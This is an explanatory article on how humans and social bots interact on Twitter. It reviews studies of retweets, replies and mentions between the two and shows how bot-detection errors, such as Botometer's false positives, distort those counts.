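# How social bots and humans interact on Twitter, and why humans rarely reply to bots

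## What social bots are and how accounts interact on Twitter

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software, often made to look like a person's account. Researchers have studied social bots since about 2010 on Twitter, a platform for short public posts that was renamed X in 2023. They have found that humans seldom reply to bots, although bots often address them. Even so, many researchers consider bots partly responsible for the spread of false stories and for hostility between political camps.

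In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) cite counts from the 2017 Catalan independence referendum in which 19% of all interactions ran from bots to humans and only 3% from humans to bots. They also conclude that bots play an important part in political misinformation. In their explanation, bots work indirectly, by making posts look popular, which affects what the platform's recommendation system shows to everyone else, and by exploiting human habits such as the wish to see one's own views confirmed. That may be right, but the counts depend on how bots and interactions are defined.

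### Bots, trolls and the accounts in between

Scholars disagree on how to define a social bot. In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) collected eighteen definitions from academic work published from 2016 to 2024. Some require the account to imitate a person, a few require it to be malicious, and many require only that software control it. Ng and Carley define a bot broadly, as an automated account that creates, distributes or collects content, or that forms or dissolves relationships with other accounts. They leave out purpose because the same program can be used for good or harm. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe Twitter's social bots more narrowly, as covert accounts "designed to impersonate humans". A weather service that posts a forecast every hour is a bot under the broad definition but not under the narrow one.

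Openly automated accounts of that sort can be popular. Twitter's *The secret world of good bots* describes Turbovax, which posted vaccine appointments to 160,000 followers, and a 2021 trial in which ten developers volunteered to label their 532 bots as automated. According to X's *About automated account labels*, the label also shows which human-run account manages the bot. X's *Developer Guidelines*, as they stood in November 2026, make the label compulsory and forbid automated accounts from posing as people or mentioning strangers uninvited. A bot may reply only to someone who engaged with it first, and only once per interaction. If an AI system writes the replies, the developer needs X's approval first. A bot that follows these rules therefore rarely starts a conversation.

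A troll account is a deceptive account that a person runs, often for pay, so it is not a bot even if its posts are repetitive. The difference matters when explaining replies because a person can keep an argument going for as long as it is useful, which the simple software of the 2010s could not do.

Many accounts mix human and software control, and researchers often call these cyborgs. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, wrote that it was unclear how to label them or how common they were. They found some harmless cases, such as accounts that may belong to people who had stopped using Twitter but whose connected apps still posted there whenever they shared something on YouTube or Instagram. Hacked accounts and false identities that people run by hand further blur the border between bot and human, which Tsvetkova and colleagues note is an inherent limit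 on detection.

### Six ways to interact

Twitter users have six common ways to interact with another account. These differ in how much effort they take, who sees them, and what researchers can find in the data.

| Action | Effort for the sender | Who sees it | Whom the data record at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | One tap | The followed account, through a notification | The followed account |
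| Like | One tap | The post's author, through a notification | The post's author |
| Retweet (now "repost") | One tap | The author and the sender's followers | The original author, even if the sender found the post through someone else |
| Quote | Writing a comment on the post | The author and the sender's followers | The author of the quoted post |
| Mention | Typing @ and a username in a post | The named account, through a notification, and usually the sender's followers | The named account |
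| Reply | Reading a post and writing an answer | The author, through a notification, and mainly people who follow both accounts | The account that receives the answer |

The effort in the second column is human effort. A program can type a username as easily as it can tap a button, and can do so thousands of times a day, but it is harder for it to write an answer that fits what someone else has just said. The averages in Ng and Carley's data are consistent with this. Bots used slightly more mentions per post than humans (1.18 against 1.10) and more hashtags, while humans used more replies and quotes.

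A mention is also an easy way to get attention. According to X's *About the Notifications timeline*, users can see there who has followed them and who has liked, retweeted or answered their posts. A bot with no followers can therefore make its name appear in the notifications of a senator or a film star, though the data do not record whether that person looks.

Retweets need the most careful interpretation. Twitter's data attribute every reshare to the original poster, which hides the path the post took (*Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, 2024).

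According to the same study, this problem is often overlooked. It can make counts of bot traffic too low or too high. Suppose a human writes a post, a bot retweets it, and a second human sees the bot's retweet and retweets it too. The data show one human retweeting another and omit the bot's role as a relay. Now suppose a bot writes the post, a journalist retweets it, and 500 of the journalist's followers do the same. The data show 501 humans retweeting a bot, though 500 of them saw the post through a journalist they follow.

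A retweet usually carries some approval. *What Do Retweets Indicate?* combined a survey of users with a review of over 100 research papers, and found that retweeting signals interest in a message, trust in it and its author, and agreement with it, though much less so for journalists. Quotes are more ambiguous. In *A First Look at the Political Uses of Quote Retweets*, Bruns (2016) reports from a talk by the researcher Yelena Mejova that Twitter introduced the quote feature in April 2015, and that the added space lets people comment on a post without endorsing it.

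Replies have the smallest audience of the written forms. Twitter's *What are replies and mentions?*, a help page from January 2014, says that a reply appeared only in the timelines of people who followed both the sender and the recipient. Twitter's *About replies and mentions* described much the same practice in May 2020, in the middle of the period that most bot studies cover. For most of that period, then, a reply to a bot with few followers appeared in almost nobody's timeline. Today the platform also shows users replies that it selects as relevant to them, according to X's *About different types of posts*. The 2014 page also says that a reply began with the recipient's username, so a study that counts every username in a post will count replies as mentions.

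### Reading a two-by-two table of traffic

Studies of bot traffic usually sort interactions by who started them and who received them. Here is an invented example with 1,000 interactions.

| | To humans | To bots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From humans | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| From bots | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Humans sent 80 of the 1,000 interactions to bots, which is 8% of all traffic. Humans started 800 interactions in total, so the human-to-bot share, the fraction of human-started interactions that went to bots, is 80 out of 800, or 10%. Bots sent 150 of their 200 interactions to humans, or 75%. Some studies divide by all interactions and others by the interactions one group started, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

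Whether 10% is low depends on the baseline, the share expected if people chose whom to interact with regardless of whether the account was a bot. If bots make up 20% of accounts and every account is equally likely to be chosen, the baseline is 20%, or 160 interactions, and humans interacted with bots half as often as expected. But people can only respond to what they see. If bots wrote 5% of the posts in people's timelines, the baseline falls to 40 interactions, and the 80 observed are twice the expected number.

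Combining retweets and replies into one figure also hides the difference between them. For example, if humans made 500 retweets and 300 replies, and 72 of the retweets and 8 of the replies went to bots, then the human-to-bot share would be 14.4% for retweets, 2.7% for replies, and 10% for the two combined. The table also counts actions rather than accounts, so all 72 retweets could be of one popular news bot.

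Finally, studies differ in the direction they assign to retweets. Varol and colleagues draw an arrow from the author to the account that retweets, following the path of the information, while Ng and Carley draw it from the account that retweets to the author. When a human retweets a bot, the first convention therefore counts the interaction as "bot to human" and the second as "human to bot". Both conventions draw mentions in the same direction.

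### From a bot score to a label

To fill in such a table, researchers have to label every account, and with millions of accounts they use a detection program. Varol and colleagues trained theirs on about 15,000 bots that earlier researchers had caught with decoy accounts and 16,000 verified humans, using 1,150 features such as posting times, wording and the accounts each user interacted with. The program gives each new account a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bot-like accounts. Researchers pick a threshold and treat every account above it as a bot. *Social Bots’ Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies*, a study of posts about Covid-19, set the threshold at 0.5 for scores from Botometer, the later name of Varol and colleagues' program. Ng and Carley set it at 0.7 for a different program, BotHunter. The choice matters because many accounts score in the middle. In the data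 of Varol and colleagues, older and simpler bots clustered around 0.9, but newer ones around 0.6. A higher threshold mislabels fewer humans as bots but more bots as humans, and either error puts interactions in the wrong cell of the table.

### How many accounts are bots

Varol and colleagues estimated that between 9% and 15% of active English-language accounts were bots. They monitored about a tenth of all public tweets for three months from October 2015 and kept the roughly 14 million accounts that had posted at least 200 times in total and at least 90 times in those months. The estimate varied with the data used to train the model. Training only on the older decoy-caught bots gave 9%, training on accounts that volunteers had recently labelled by hand gave 15%, and mixtures of the two gave figures in between. Varol and colleagues thought even 15% might be too low, since a good enough bot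 would also fool the volunteers. Twitter's own estimate, in a 2014 report to the US financial regulator, was 5% to 8.5% of its users.

Ng and Carley put the figure at about 20%. Their data cover more than 200 million users and about 5 billion tweets from seven events between 2018 and 2021, including elections in Asia, Canada and the United States, the release of two superhero films, and the coronavirus pandemic. The size of the sample is a little misleading, because the pandemic dataset supplies about 209 million of the users, but the headline figure is an average that gives each event equal weight (21.9%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points).

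The two figures differ mostly because they describe different populations. Varol and colleagues sampled active accounts regardless of what they posted about. Ng and Carley collected posts by hashtag and keyword around events that attract campaigners, and they note that the share of bots rises when a topic is politically charged. Collecting by hashtag probably raised their figure further, since bots use more hashtags. The programs, thresholds and years also differ, so the difference between 15% and 20% does not show that the share of bots grew. A more basic problem, described in *BotPercent* (2023), is that programs built to classify single accounts are often poorly calibrated, and adding up their results can give a biased estimate for a whole community. *BotPercent* addresses this by combining several detectors, training them on more than 1.2 million labelled users and calibrating the result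 for groups.

Bots can also account for a larger share of posts than of accounts. The average bot in Ng and Carley's data had posted 56,779 times over its life and the average human 10,695 times, so bots, a fifth of the accounts, could have written more than half of the posts. For each account in their networks, some of which were samples, Ng and Carley also calculated what percentage of its contacts were bots, counting retweets, quotes, mentions and replies in either direction. The average was 7.31% for humans and 9.66% for bots, both far below bots' share of accounts, about 20%. For humans it ranged from 3.77% in the pandemic data to 12.16% in the Asian elections. Because these figures combine both directions and all four actions, it is impossible to tell from them whether humans ignored the bots or the bots reached few people.

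Few researchers could repeat either study today. Both teams relied on Twitter's API, the interface through which outside programs read the platform's data, and Twitter ended free research access to it in 2023. In its guidelines of November 2026, X threatens permanent suspension for scraping, which means collecting posts by program without the API. The company mentions special provisions for non-commercial research under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and tells other academics to contact it about limits on sharing data. It also forbids developers to infer or store a user's political beliefs, though it may allow aggregate research that keeps no personal identifiers. Studies of polarisation can hardly be done without inferring those beliefs. Most large counts of who interacts with whom therefore date from 2016 to 2020, before large language models made fluent automatic replies easy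 to produce.

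## How often humans and bots address each other

The figures of 19% and 3% that Tsvetkova and colleagues cite for the Catalan independence referendum come from *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* by Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018). They collected nearly 4 million Twitter posts by almost a million accounts from 22 September to 3 October 2017, a period that included the vote on 1 October. A trained classifier labelled nearly one in three accounts as a bot. They then counted the retweets, mentions and replies within and between the groups of humans and bots.

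| | To humans | To bots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From humans | 76% | 3% | 79% |
| From bots | 19% | 2% | 21% |

Stella and colleagues show these shares in a flow chart and repeat only the 19% in the text, so the table follows Tsvetkova and colleagues in where it places the 3% and the 2%. By these figures, humans sent 3 of every 79 interactions to bots, or about 4%, and bots sent 19 of every 21 to humans, or about 90%. Swapping the 3% and the 2% would make the human-to-bot share lower.

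Of the bot-to-human traffic, 74% was bots retweeting people and 25% was mentions, which leaves about 1% for replies. Yet bots wrote 38.8% of all the replies in the data. Stella and colleagues infer from this that bots preferred to reply. Both figures can be right only if replies of every kind made up a few percent of the traffic, so bots sent few replies despite their large share of them.

Bots wrote 23.6% of the posts but received about 4% of humans' interactions. If humans had spread their interactions in proportion to posts, bots would have received nearly 19 of the 79 points, about six times the 3 they did receive.

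The real shortfall was probably smaller. The 23.6% covers all posts, including retweets, and an account that mostly retweets gives other people little of its own to respond to. Human coders who read a sample of 2,413 posts found that the bots mainly promoted news headlines from popular accounts. Twitter's data omit intermediate retweeters, so when someone shared such a headline from a bot's retweet, the data show only a retweet of the account that first posted it.

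Even so, humans in this discussion can hardly have retweeted bots' own posts often. If retweets made up three quarters of the humans' traffic, as they did of the bots' traffic to humans, at most 5% of human retweets were of bots' posts.

The average also combines two political camps that differed greatly. Stella and colleagues examined a core of about 12,000 accounts with strong ties, meaning a retweet plus a mention or reply. In this core, supporters of independence directed almost 100 times as many interactions at bots as their opponents did. Each camp had about 6,300 accounts, and bots made up 18% of one and 12% of the other, so the number of bots does not explain the gap. But the core had only about 16,000 ties, so the lower count must have been very small, which makes the ratio unstable.

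### Retweets

Retweeting followed a very different pattern in American data. Luceri, Cardoso and Giordano (2020), in *Down the bot hole*, studied discussion of the November 2018 US midterm elections from December 2017 to December 2018. They started with posts collected by keyword at George Washington University, but 26% had disappeared from Twitter by the time they tried to download them. They kept 98 million of the remaining posts, from 943,000 accounts that they had already scored with Botometer.

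| | Bots | Humans | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 184,545 | 758,581 | 20% |
| Original posts | 5.7 million | 9.6 million | 37% |
| Retweets made | 32.7 million | 39.4 million | 45% |
| Replies made | 1.8 million | 3.9 million | 32% |

Luceri and colleagues report that more than one in three human retweets were of a bot's post, which is roughly consistent with their other figures. Bots made 45% of all retweets and divided them equally between human and bot authors, so bots retweeting bots accounted for about 23% of the total. Posts by bots received 41% of all retweets, which leaves 18% for humans retweeting bots. Since humans made 55% of all retweets, about a third of their retweets were of bots' posts.

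Bots wrote 37% of the original posts and received a third of the human retweets, so humans retweeted them nearly in proportion to their output. On average, humans retweeted a bot's post about 2.3 times and a human's post about 2.7 times. Bots were only a fifth of the accounts, but they received more human retweets per account than humans did because they posted more.

The same goes for a difference between liberals and conservatives that Luceri, Deb and colleagues (2019) had found in *Red Bots Do It Better*, using a shorter sample from the same election, with 2.6 million posts by about 997,000 accounts from 6 October to 19 November 2018. They treated every account with a Botometer score above 0.3 as a bot, because that score matched the old 0.5 after the program's designers recalibrated it. They inferred each account's political side from the news sites it linked to and the accounts it retweeted.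 Posts by liberal bots made up 14.1% of the retweets by liberal humans, and posts by conservative bots made up 25.6% of the retweets by conservative humans.

The researchers concluded that the conservative bots were much more effective. But conservative bots wrote 43% of the posts on their side, while liberal bots wrote 23% on theirs. Dividing the share of retweets by the share of posts gives about 0.6 for both. Humans on both sides were therefore about equally willing to retweet a given bot post, and the conservative bots' advantage in retweets came from their larger share of posts.

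*Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) found a still higher share in discussion of climate activism. When only accounts scoring at least 0.75 counted as bots, 45% of human retweets were of posts by bots. However, suspected bots were unusually common in this discussion, making up 48% of accounts at the study's ordinary threshold.

The earliest large election count fits this pattern but is harder to turn into a percentage. In *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, Bessi and Ferrara (2016) collected 20.7 million posts by 2.8 million accounts between 16 September and 21 October 2016. Because Twitter limited how many accounts they could look up, they scored only the 50,000 most active ones. They found 7,183 bots and extrapolated that the whole discussion included about 400,000, which made up 15% of accounts and produced 19%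 of posts. Their estimate of the number of bots is probably too high, since very active accounts are more often bots. In the midterm data, bots made up 38% of the accounts that posted more than once a day but only 20% of all accounts.

Bessi and Ferrara report no significant difference between how much humans retweeted bots and how much they retweeted other humans. They base this on curves that show what fraction of accounts made at least a given number of retweets of each kind, not the total number of retweets. If the totals were also equal, humans would have given half their retweets to accounts that wrote a fifth of the posts, a share well above the rates in the midterm data. It is safer to conclude only that humans commonly retweeted bots.

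*Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues, 2018) examined retweets in six Twitter discussions from 2015 to 2018, including those about the Black Lives Matter movement, a Hungarian election and the leak of emails from Emmanuel Macron's French presidential campaign. For each human account, the paper divided the number of retweets the account gave to bots by the number of different bots it retweeted, and did the same for humans. In all six discussions, people retweeted each human they shared more often, on average, than each bot they shared. This measure leaves out the bots that a person never retweeted, so bots could still receive a large share of all retweets. For example, someone who retweets ten bots once each and five humans twice each gives half of their retweets to bots, but retweets only the humans more than once.

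### Replies

In the year-long midterm data, humans replied to bots far less readily than they retweeted them. Luceri and colleagues report that around 12% of human replies went to bots. Bots had written 37% of the original posts, so humans replied to them about a third as often as their output would predict. People can also reply to replies, but including those lowers the bots' share of output only to 36%.

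It is not entirely clear what the 12% is a percentage of. The paper describes it as a share of human replies, but the accompanying retweet figures, 59% and 41%, are shares of all retweets by humans and bots together. If the 12% is also a share of all replies, of which humans wrote 68%, then about 18% of human replies would have gone to bots. That would still be only half the share expected from the bots' output.

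*Red Bots Do It Better*, by Luceri and colleagues, covers the shorter midterm sample and explicitly measures replies to bots as a share of all human replies. Replies to bots made up 4.5% of the replies by liberal humans and 15.5% of those by conservative humans. The year-long figure of 12% lies between the two. The number of bot posts explains only part of the difference between the sides. Liberals replied to bots about a fifth as often as the bots' share of posts would predict, and conservatives a little over a third as often. Conservatives were therefore more likely than liberals to reply to a given bot post, though they were no more likely to retweet it.

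Averages per person are in the same range. *A Behavioural Analysis of Credulous Twitter Users* (2021) compared ordinary users with "credulous" users, who follow an unusually large number of bots. On average, ordinary users sent 10.8% of their replies to bots, and credulous users sent 13.8%. The share varied much more within each group than between the two, with standard deviations of 14 and 15 percentage points, so the averages don't describe many individuals well.

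Bessi and Ferrara report that during the 2016 election, humans exchanged replies with other humans at a rate about ten times higher than with bots. If that ratio also holds for total replies, about 9% of human replies went to bots. Bots wrote about 19% of the posts, so humans replied to them roughly half as often as expected from the bots' share of posts, which is weaker avoidance than the tenfold difference suggests.

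The count from Spain does not support the same conclusion, although it seems to. Pastor-Galindo, Zago and colleagues (2020), in *Spotting political social bots in Twitter*, collected 5.8 million posts by 783,000 accounts from 4 October to 11 November 2019, around a general election. They ranked the accounts by Botometer score, labelled the top 5% as bots and the bottom 75% as humans, and discarded the rest as uncertain. This method fixed the proportion of bots in advance, so that proportion is not an estimate of how many there were.

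Retweets made up 95% of the interactions that humans directed at bots and 97% of those they directed at all accounts. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues take the first figure to mean that humans tend to retweet bots instead of quoting or answering them, but humans in this discussion rarely replied to bots or to other humans.

Their percentages allow an estimate of how often humans replied to or quoted bots compared with other humans. The estimate excludes human-to-human retweets, which were the great majority of the traffic. Of the remaining interactions, 66.4% involved a bot, and the other 33.6% were humans replying to or quoting humans. Bots were the target of 37% of the remaining interactions that humans initiated, or about 20% of all the remaining interactions. One twentieth of that 20%, about 1%, was replies and quotes. Humans therefore addressed about one reply or quote to a bot for every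 34 they addressed to each other, so bots received just under 3% of humans' replies and quotes.

Bots in the Spanish data wrote only 2.4% of the original posts by labelled accounts, so humans replied to or quoted them about as often as expected. By the same calculation, bots received about 1.5% of human retweets, which is below their share of posts. The estimate for replies and quotes combines the two actions and is based on only about 3,000 of them, but it does not suggest that Spanish users avoided talking to bots in particular.

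### Mentions, follows and likes

People may treat bots differently outside elections, and Varol and colleagues studied accounts active on any subject. In this part of their work, they grouped accounts by bot score and plotted the scores of the accounts each group mentioned and retweeted, without using a threshold to separate bots from humans.

Humans retweeted mostly accounts with low bot scores, but also some with high ones, and Varol and colleagues suggest that these bots post things people find interesting. Humans showed no such interest in bots when mentioning other accounts. More sophisticated bots, with scores from 0.5 to 0.7, likewise retweeted humans but did not mention them. The simplest bots, with scores above 0.8, tended to retweet each other and mention the more sophisticated bots. In the Catalan data, by contrast, mentions made up a quarter of the bot-to-human traffic. This may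 be because a political campaign gives a bot's owner a reason to get particular people's attention.

Varol and colleagues also mapped 46 billion follow relations and found that humans mostly followed other humans. This is weak evidence of a preference, because they estimated that at least 85% of the accounts were human, so someone following accounts at random would also follow mostly humans. The followers of humans included a second cluster with bot scores around 0.5, which suggests that a number of the more sophisticated bots followed people. Simple bots also had some human followers, for instance when they shared news.

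Reciprocity, the fraction of the accounts a user follows that follow back, better indicates how people respond. It was highest for humans and fell as the bot score rose. For most of the simplest bots it was below 0.2. Varol and colleagues think these bots may have followed people at random. A small group of simple bots had a reciprocity close to 1, possibly because they belonged to networks of bots that followed each other.

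Likes are the least studied of these actions. *Social Bots' Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) classified 22% of the accounts in its sample as bots and found that more than 85% of the bots' posts had received likes. A count of likes does not show whether people or other bots gave them. The shorter midterm study avoids this problem by counting only retweets by humans. It found that 35% of the bots' posts had at least one, and the figure was almost the same for liberal and conservative bots.

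### How much of the bots' activity goes to humans

In Catalonia the bots favoured humans, who wrote 76% of the posts but received 90% of the bots' interactions. In Spain only 2% of the bots' activity was directed at other bots, but humans had written nearly 98% of the original posts by labelled accounts, so bots that picked posts at random would have produced the same result.

In other discussions, bots retweeted each other more. During the midterm year, humans wrote 63% of the original posts but received only half of the bots' retweets. In the weeks around the election, liberal bots gave 71% of their retweets to liberal humans and 22% to other liberal bots, while conservative bots gave 52% to conservative humans and 43% to other conservative bots. In the study of climate activists, only 29% of the bots' retweets were of posts by humans. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding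 engagement*, the published version of that study, reports similar flows between bots and humans in posts about Black Lives Matter after the death of George Floyd.

Bessi and Ferrara found that bots replied to other bots considerably more than to humans during the 2016 American election, but in the 2018 election bots replied mainly to humans. Luceri, Cardoso and Giordano suspect that bots had become better at starting conversations but still could not keep people in them. The change may be partly due to measurement, because the two studies used different versions of Botometer and selected their accounts differently.

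### What "rarely" means

The share of bots differed so much between discussions that these counts are comparable only relative to a baseline. In the last column below, a value of 1 means that humans responded to bots in proportion to how much the bots posted.

| Discussion | Human action | Share going to bots | Bots' share of posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalonia, 2017 | All three combined | 4% | 24% of all posts | 0.2 |
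| US midterms, whole year | Retweets | 34% | 37% of original posts | 0.9 |
| US midterms, whole year | Replies | 12% | 37% of original posts | 0.3 |
| US midterms, liberals, Oct–Nov 2018 | Retweets | 14.1% | 23% of all posts | 0.6 |
| US midterms, liberals, Oct–Nov 2018 | Replies | 4.5% | 23% of all posts | 0.2 |
| US midterms, conservatives, Oct–Nov 2018 | Retweets | 25.6% | 43% of all posts | 0.6 |
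| US midterms, conservatives, Oct–Nov 2018 | Replies | 15.5% | 43% of all posts | 0.4 |
| Spain, 2019 (estimated) | Retweets | 1.5% | 2.4% of original posts | 0.6 |
| Spain, 2019 (estimated) | Replies and quotes | 3% | 2.4% of original posts | 1.2 |

The ratios that use all posts are probably somewhat too low, because bots retweet more than humans do and their share of all posts overstates how much they wrote themselves. None of the baselines accounts for how many people saw a post, which only Twitter could have measured.

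For American politics between 2016 and 2018, the claim that humans rarely interact with bots holds for replies but not for retweets. Replies to bots were rare relative to how much the bots posted and how often people retweeted them, but they still made up roughly one human reply in eight, or one in six if the 12% refers to all replies. Mentions of bots also seem to have been rare, but the evidence for this is mostly the curves of Varol and colleagues.

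The pattern is less certain outside the United States. Catalan users apparently retweeted bots' own posts very little, but Spanish users replied to bots about as much as to anyone else. The result that differs most is from an Italian election, where humans directed 41% of their replies and 56% of their mentions at bots, according to *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events*.

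## How mistakes in identifying bots change the counts

Data from the Italian election of March 2018 seem to contradict the American and Catalan counts. *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events*, which covers 966,483 posts by 194,273 accounts, reports that 46% of all interactions went from humans to bots. Bots started only about 6% of the interactions, so humans sent roughly half of theirs to bots. The share was similar for retweets (43%) and replies (41%), although the classifier had labelled only 13.4% of the accounts as bots.

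Massimo Stella and Manlio De Domenico, who wrote the study with a third researcher, had also worked on the Catalan study, where humans sent only about 4% of their interactions to bots. In Catalonia, they and their colleagues found that humans were on average 1.8 times as central to the network as bots, meaning that someone who followed interactions from account to account at random would land on humans more often. But in Italy, bots were almost twice as central as humans.

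The likely reason is that nine of the ten largest Italian hubs, accounts with far more interactions than most, were labeled as bots but were mainly news media and politicians' public profiles. Thousands of people share a newspaper's headlines or argue with a party leader, and if a classifier labels these accounts as bots, all of those interactions count as human-to-bot traffic. This would also explain why the Italian bots received so many interactions and sent so few, which is normal for a newspaper but odd for software written to get attention.

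Labeling a newspaper's account a bot can be correct, since the newspaper may well use software to post its headlines, and Ng and Carley's broad definition counts such accounts as bots. But readers who reply to a newspaper know what they are replying to, so their replies are weak evidence of whether people talk to automated accounts that pose as people.

The researchers tested whether news media were responsible by removing everyone in the two communities that had formed around news accounts. The shares changed by only about two percentage points, so it is unlikely that newspapers alone produced the result. But the party leaders stayed in the data. The most influential accounts in the remaining communities included those of Matteo Renzi, Silvio Berlusconi and Giorgia Meloni, though the study doesn't list which of them the classifier labelled as bots.

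The study's main claim, that 1,010 "augmented humans" use bots to increase their influence, has the same weakness. The study defines them as people with strong ties to about three or more accounts, at least half of them bots. Someone who mostly retweets and mentions newspapers and politicians could meet that definition. But one person with fewer than 100 followers had ties to 2,700 supposed bots and started the most widely shared post in the data. Those accounts may have been a real bot network, but if they were retweeting that person, they added to the bot-to-human traffic and can't explain the 46%.

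The training data may have caused some of the mislabelling. They included 2,756 cyborgs and 389 Russian trolls as examples of bots, so the label covered accounts that people ran. The study's table also lists all 5,301 training accounts from a 2015 dataset as human. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, count 1,957 humans and 3,351 bots in that dataset, and the bots include fake followers that researchers had bought online. If the table is accurate, the classifier was trained on thousands of fake followers labelled as human. It would have learned that obscure accounts are human, which could have made prominent accounts look like bots. But the table may be wrong, since its total for humans also leaves out 2,463 accounts.

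### Building and testing a detector

Botometer, the program used for most of the American counts, makes such errors despite careful training. Varol and colleagues downloaded up to 200 recent posts by each bot and human in the training data, along with up to 100 recent posts that mentioned the account, and calculated the program's features from them. They then trained a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each tree classifies an account through a series of yes/no questions, and the score is roughly the share of trees that classify it as a bot.

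The next step is validation, which means testing the program on labelled accounts that were not used in training. Varol and colleagues report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program would get 1. The AUC was 0.95 on the older bots, which were caught with decoys.

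To test the program on newer bots, four volunteers labelled 3,000 active accounts by hand, 300 from each tenth of the score range. They worked from examples instead of fixed rules and spent about half a minute on each account. The AUC fell to 0.85, then rose to 0.94 after the developers added the new accounts to the training data. But these figures measure agreement with the volunteers, who agreed with each other on only 75% of the accounts that two of them labelled.

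At the threshold that Varol and colleagues considered best, the program labelled 15% of humans as bots (false positives) and 11% of bots as humans (false negatives). Accuracy was above 90% for accounts that scored below 0.4, but only 60% to 80% for those between 0.4 and 0.8, a range that includes the usual threshold of 0.5. The mislabelled humans included unusually active users, people who posted through apps connected to other platforms, and people who wrote in several languages. The program also made mistakes with organisations, whose staff often share an account and use some automation.

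### What the error rates do to a count of replies

Suppose humans write 1,000 replies and 30 of them, or 3%, go to bots. If the error rates from Varol and colleagues apply evenly to the accounts that receive the replies, the program correctly identifies the bot in about 27 of the 30 cases. It also mistakes a human for a bot in about 145 of the other 970. The study then counts about 172 replies to bots, or 17%, although most of them went to humans.

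The result depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, because far more replies go to humans than to bots. The table keeps the true share at 3% and the false-negative rate at 11%.

| Humans mislabelled as bots | Apparent share of replies to bots | Part of that share that really went to humans |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17% | 84% |
| 10% | 12% | 78% |
| 4% | 7% | 59% |
| 1% | 4% | 27% |

If a program mislabels 15% of humans as bots, a study using it would report that 15% of replies went to bots even if nobody had ever replied to one. Yet in the weeks around the 2018 midterms, only 4.5% of the replies by liberal humans went to accounts labelled as bots. Mislabelled humans can have received no more than that share. Such a low share is plausible if people mostly reply to well-known accounts and the program usually recognises those as human. When a program mislabels a well-known account,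 as the Italian classifier apparently did, the error is far larger than the average rate suggests, because every reply to that account is counted as a reply to a bot.

False positives can only make replies to bots look more common than they are, provided the program catches bots more often than it mislabels humans, so they can't explain a low count. A low count can result from missed bots. For example, if 15% of replies went to bots and the program missed four out of five of those bots, the study would find that only 3% of replies went to bots, plus whatever the false positives added.

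### When being ignored makes an account look like a bot

Some detectors treat a lack of attention from other users as a sign of automation. Ferrara (2017), in *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations*, trained a classifier on ten profile features to study the leak of Emmanuel Macron's campaign emails, and the Catalan study followed this method. Ferrara chose the features partly because bots usually have fewer followers than humans and other users seldom add them to lists. The classifier also treated every account with Twitter's verification badge as human. Botometer also uses an account's followers, how often others retweet it and how they mention it.

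Mistaking obscure users for bots can partly produce the finding that humans ignore bots. For example, a platform might have no bots at all, only 900 people who receive ten replies each and 100 obscure people who receive one each. If a program labels the obscure people as bots, bots will appear to make up 10% of accounts but get only about 1% of the replies. The same program would label popular bots as human, so replies to them would be counted as replies to humans.

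The previous section compared replies with the number of posts, which corrects for some of this because many obscure accounts also post little, but not for people who post constantly to hardly any followers. It is hard to say how much of the low reply count comes from this circularity. Researchers could test this directly by training a detector without any feature that measures attention from others and then counting the replies again.

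Stella and colleagues report that the ten-feature classifier correctly identified 99% of the bots but only 88% of the humans in its own benchmarks, so it labelled about 12% of the humans as bots. If those rates also held for the Catalan discussion, the true share of bots among the accounts was closer to a quarter than to the reported third. The classifier can't have mislabelled as many as 12% of the humans people interacted with most, since only about 4% of human interactions went to accounts it labelled as bots.

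### The dispute over Botometer

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), the best-known critics of Botometer, tested it on accounts that were clearly human or clearly bots. For *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, they collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. The accounts belonged to American and German politicians, openly labelled bots, and the people and bots that Varol and colleagues' volunteers had classified. Botometer separated American politicians from bots well (AUC 0.93) but did much worse with German politicians (0.77).

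A program with a good AUC can still produce a poor list of bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser simulated a population with 15% bots and applied a strict threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German party followers had used. Of the accounts above the threshold, 41% were human, and the program missed about 80% of the bots. These figures imply that it mislabelled only about 2.5% of the humans, but humans made up 85% of the population. The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the openly labelled bots crossed the threshold at least once, compared with 0.6% of the American politicians.

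Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, go much further and dismiss all research that relies on Botometer. In April 2018, Botometer gave 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5. By May 2019 the figure was 0.4%, perhaps because the developers had added these accounts to the training data as humans. In January 2021 it still rated the accounts of the news agency Reuters and the American president as bots. Misclassifying accounts that receive so many replies distorts a count of replies more than misclassifying thousands of people whom nobody answers.

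Gallwitz and Kreil also examined accounts that the program had labelled as bots in real discussions. They looked at the accounts' posts, timing and conversations, and often found out who ran them. They cite two further checks by other researchers.

| Accounts | Share that Botometer labelled as bots | Result of the manual check |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties, 2019 | 52% | No bots among 109 labelled accounts |
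| People posting about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 3.8% | 116 of 121 labelled accounts human with no sign of automation, 5 partly or fully automated but harmless |
| People posting about masks | 5.8% | No bots among all 500 accounts |
| People posting about Covid-19 vaccines | 10% | 1 automated account among 68 labelled ones |

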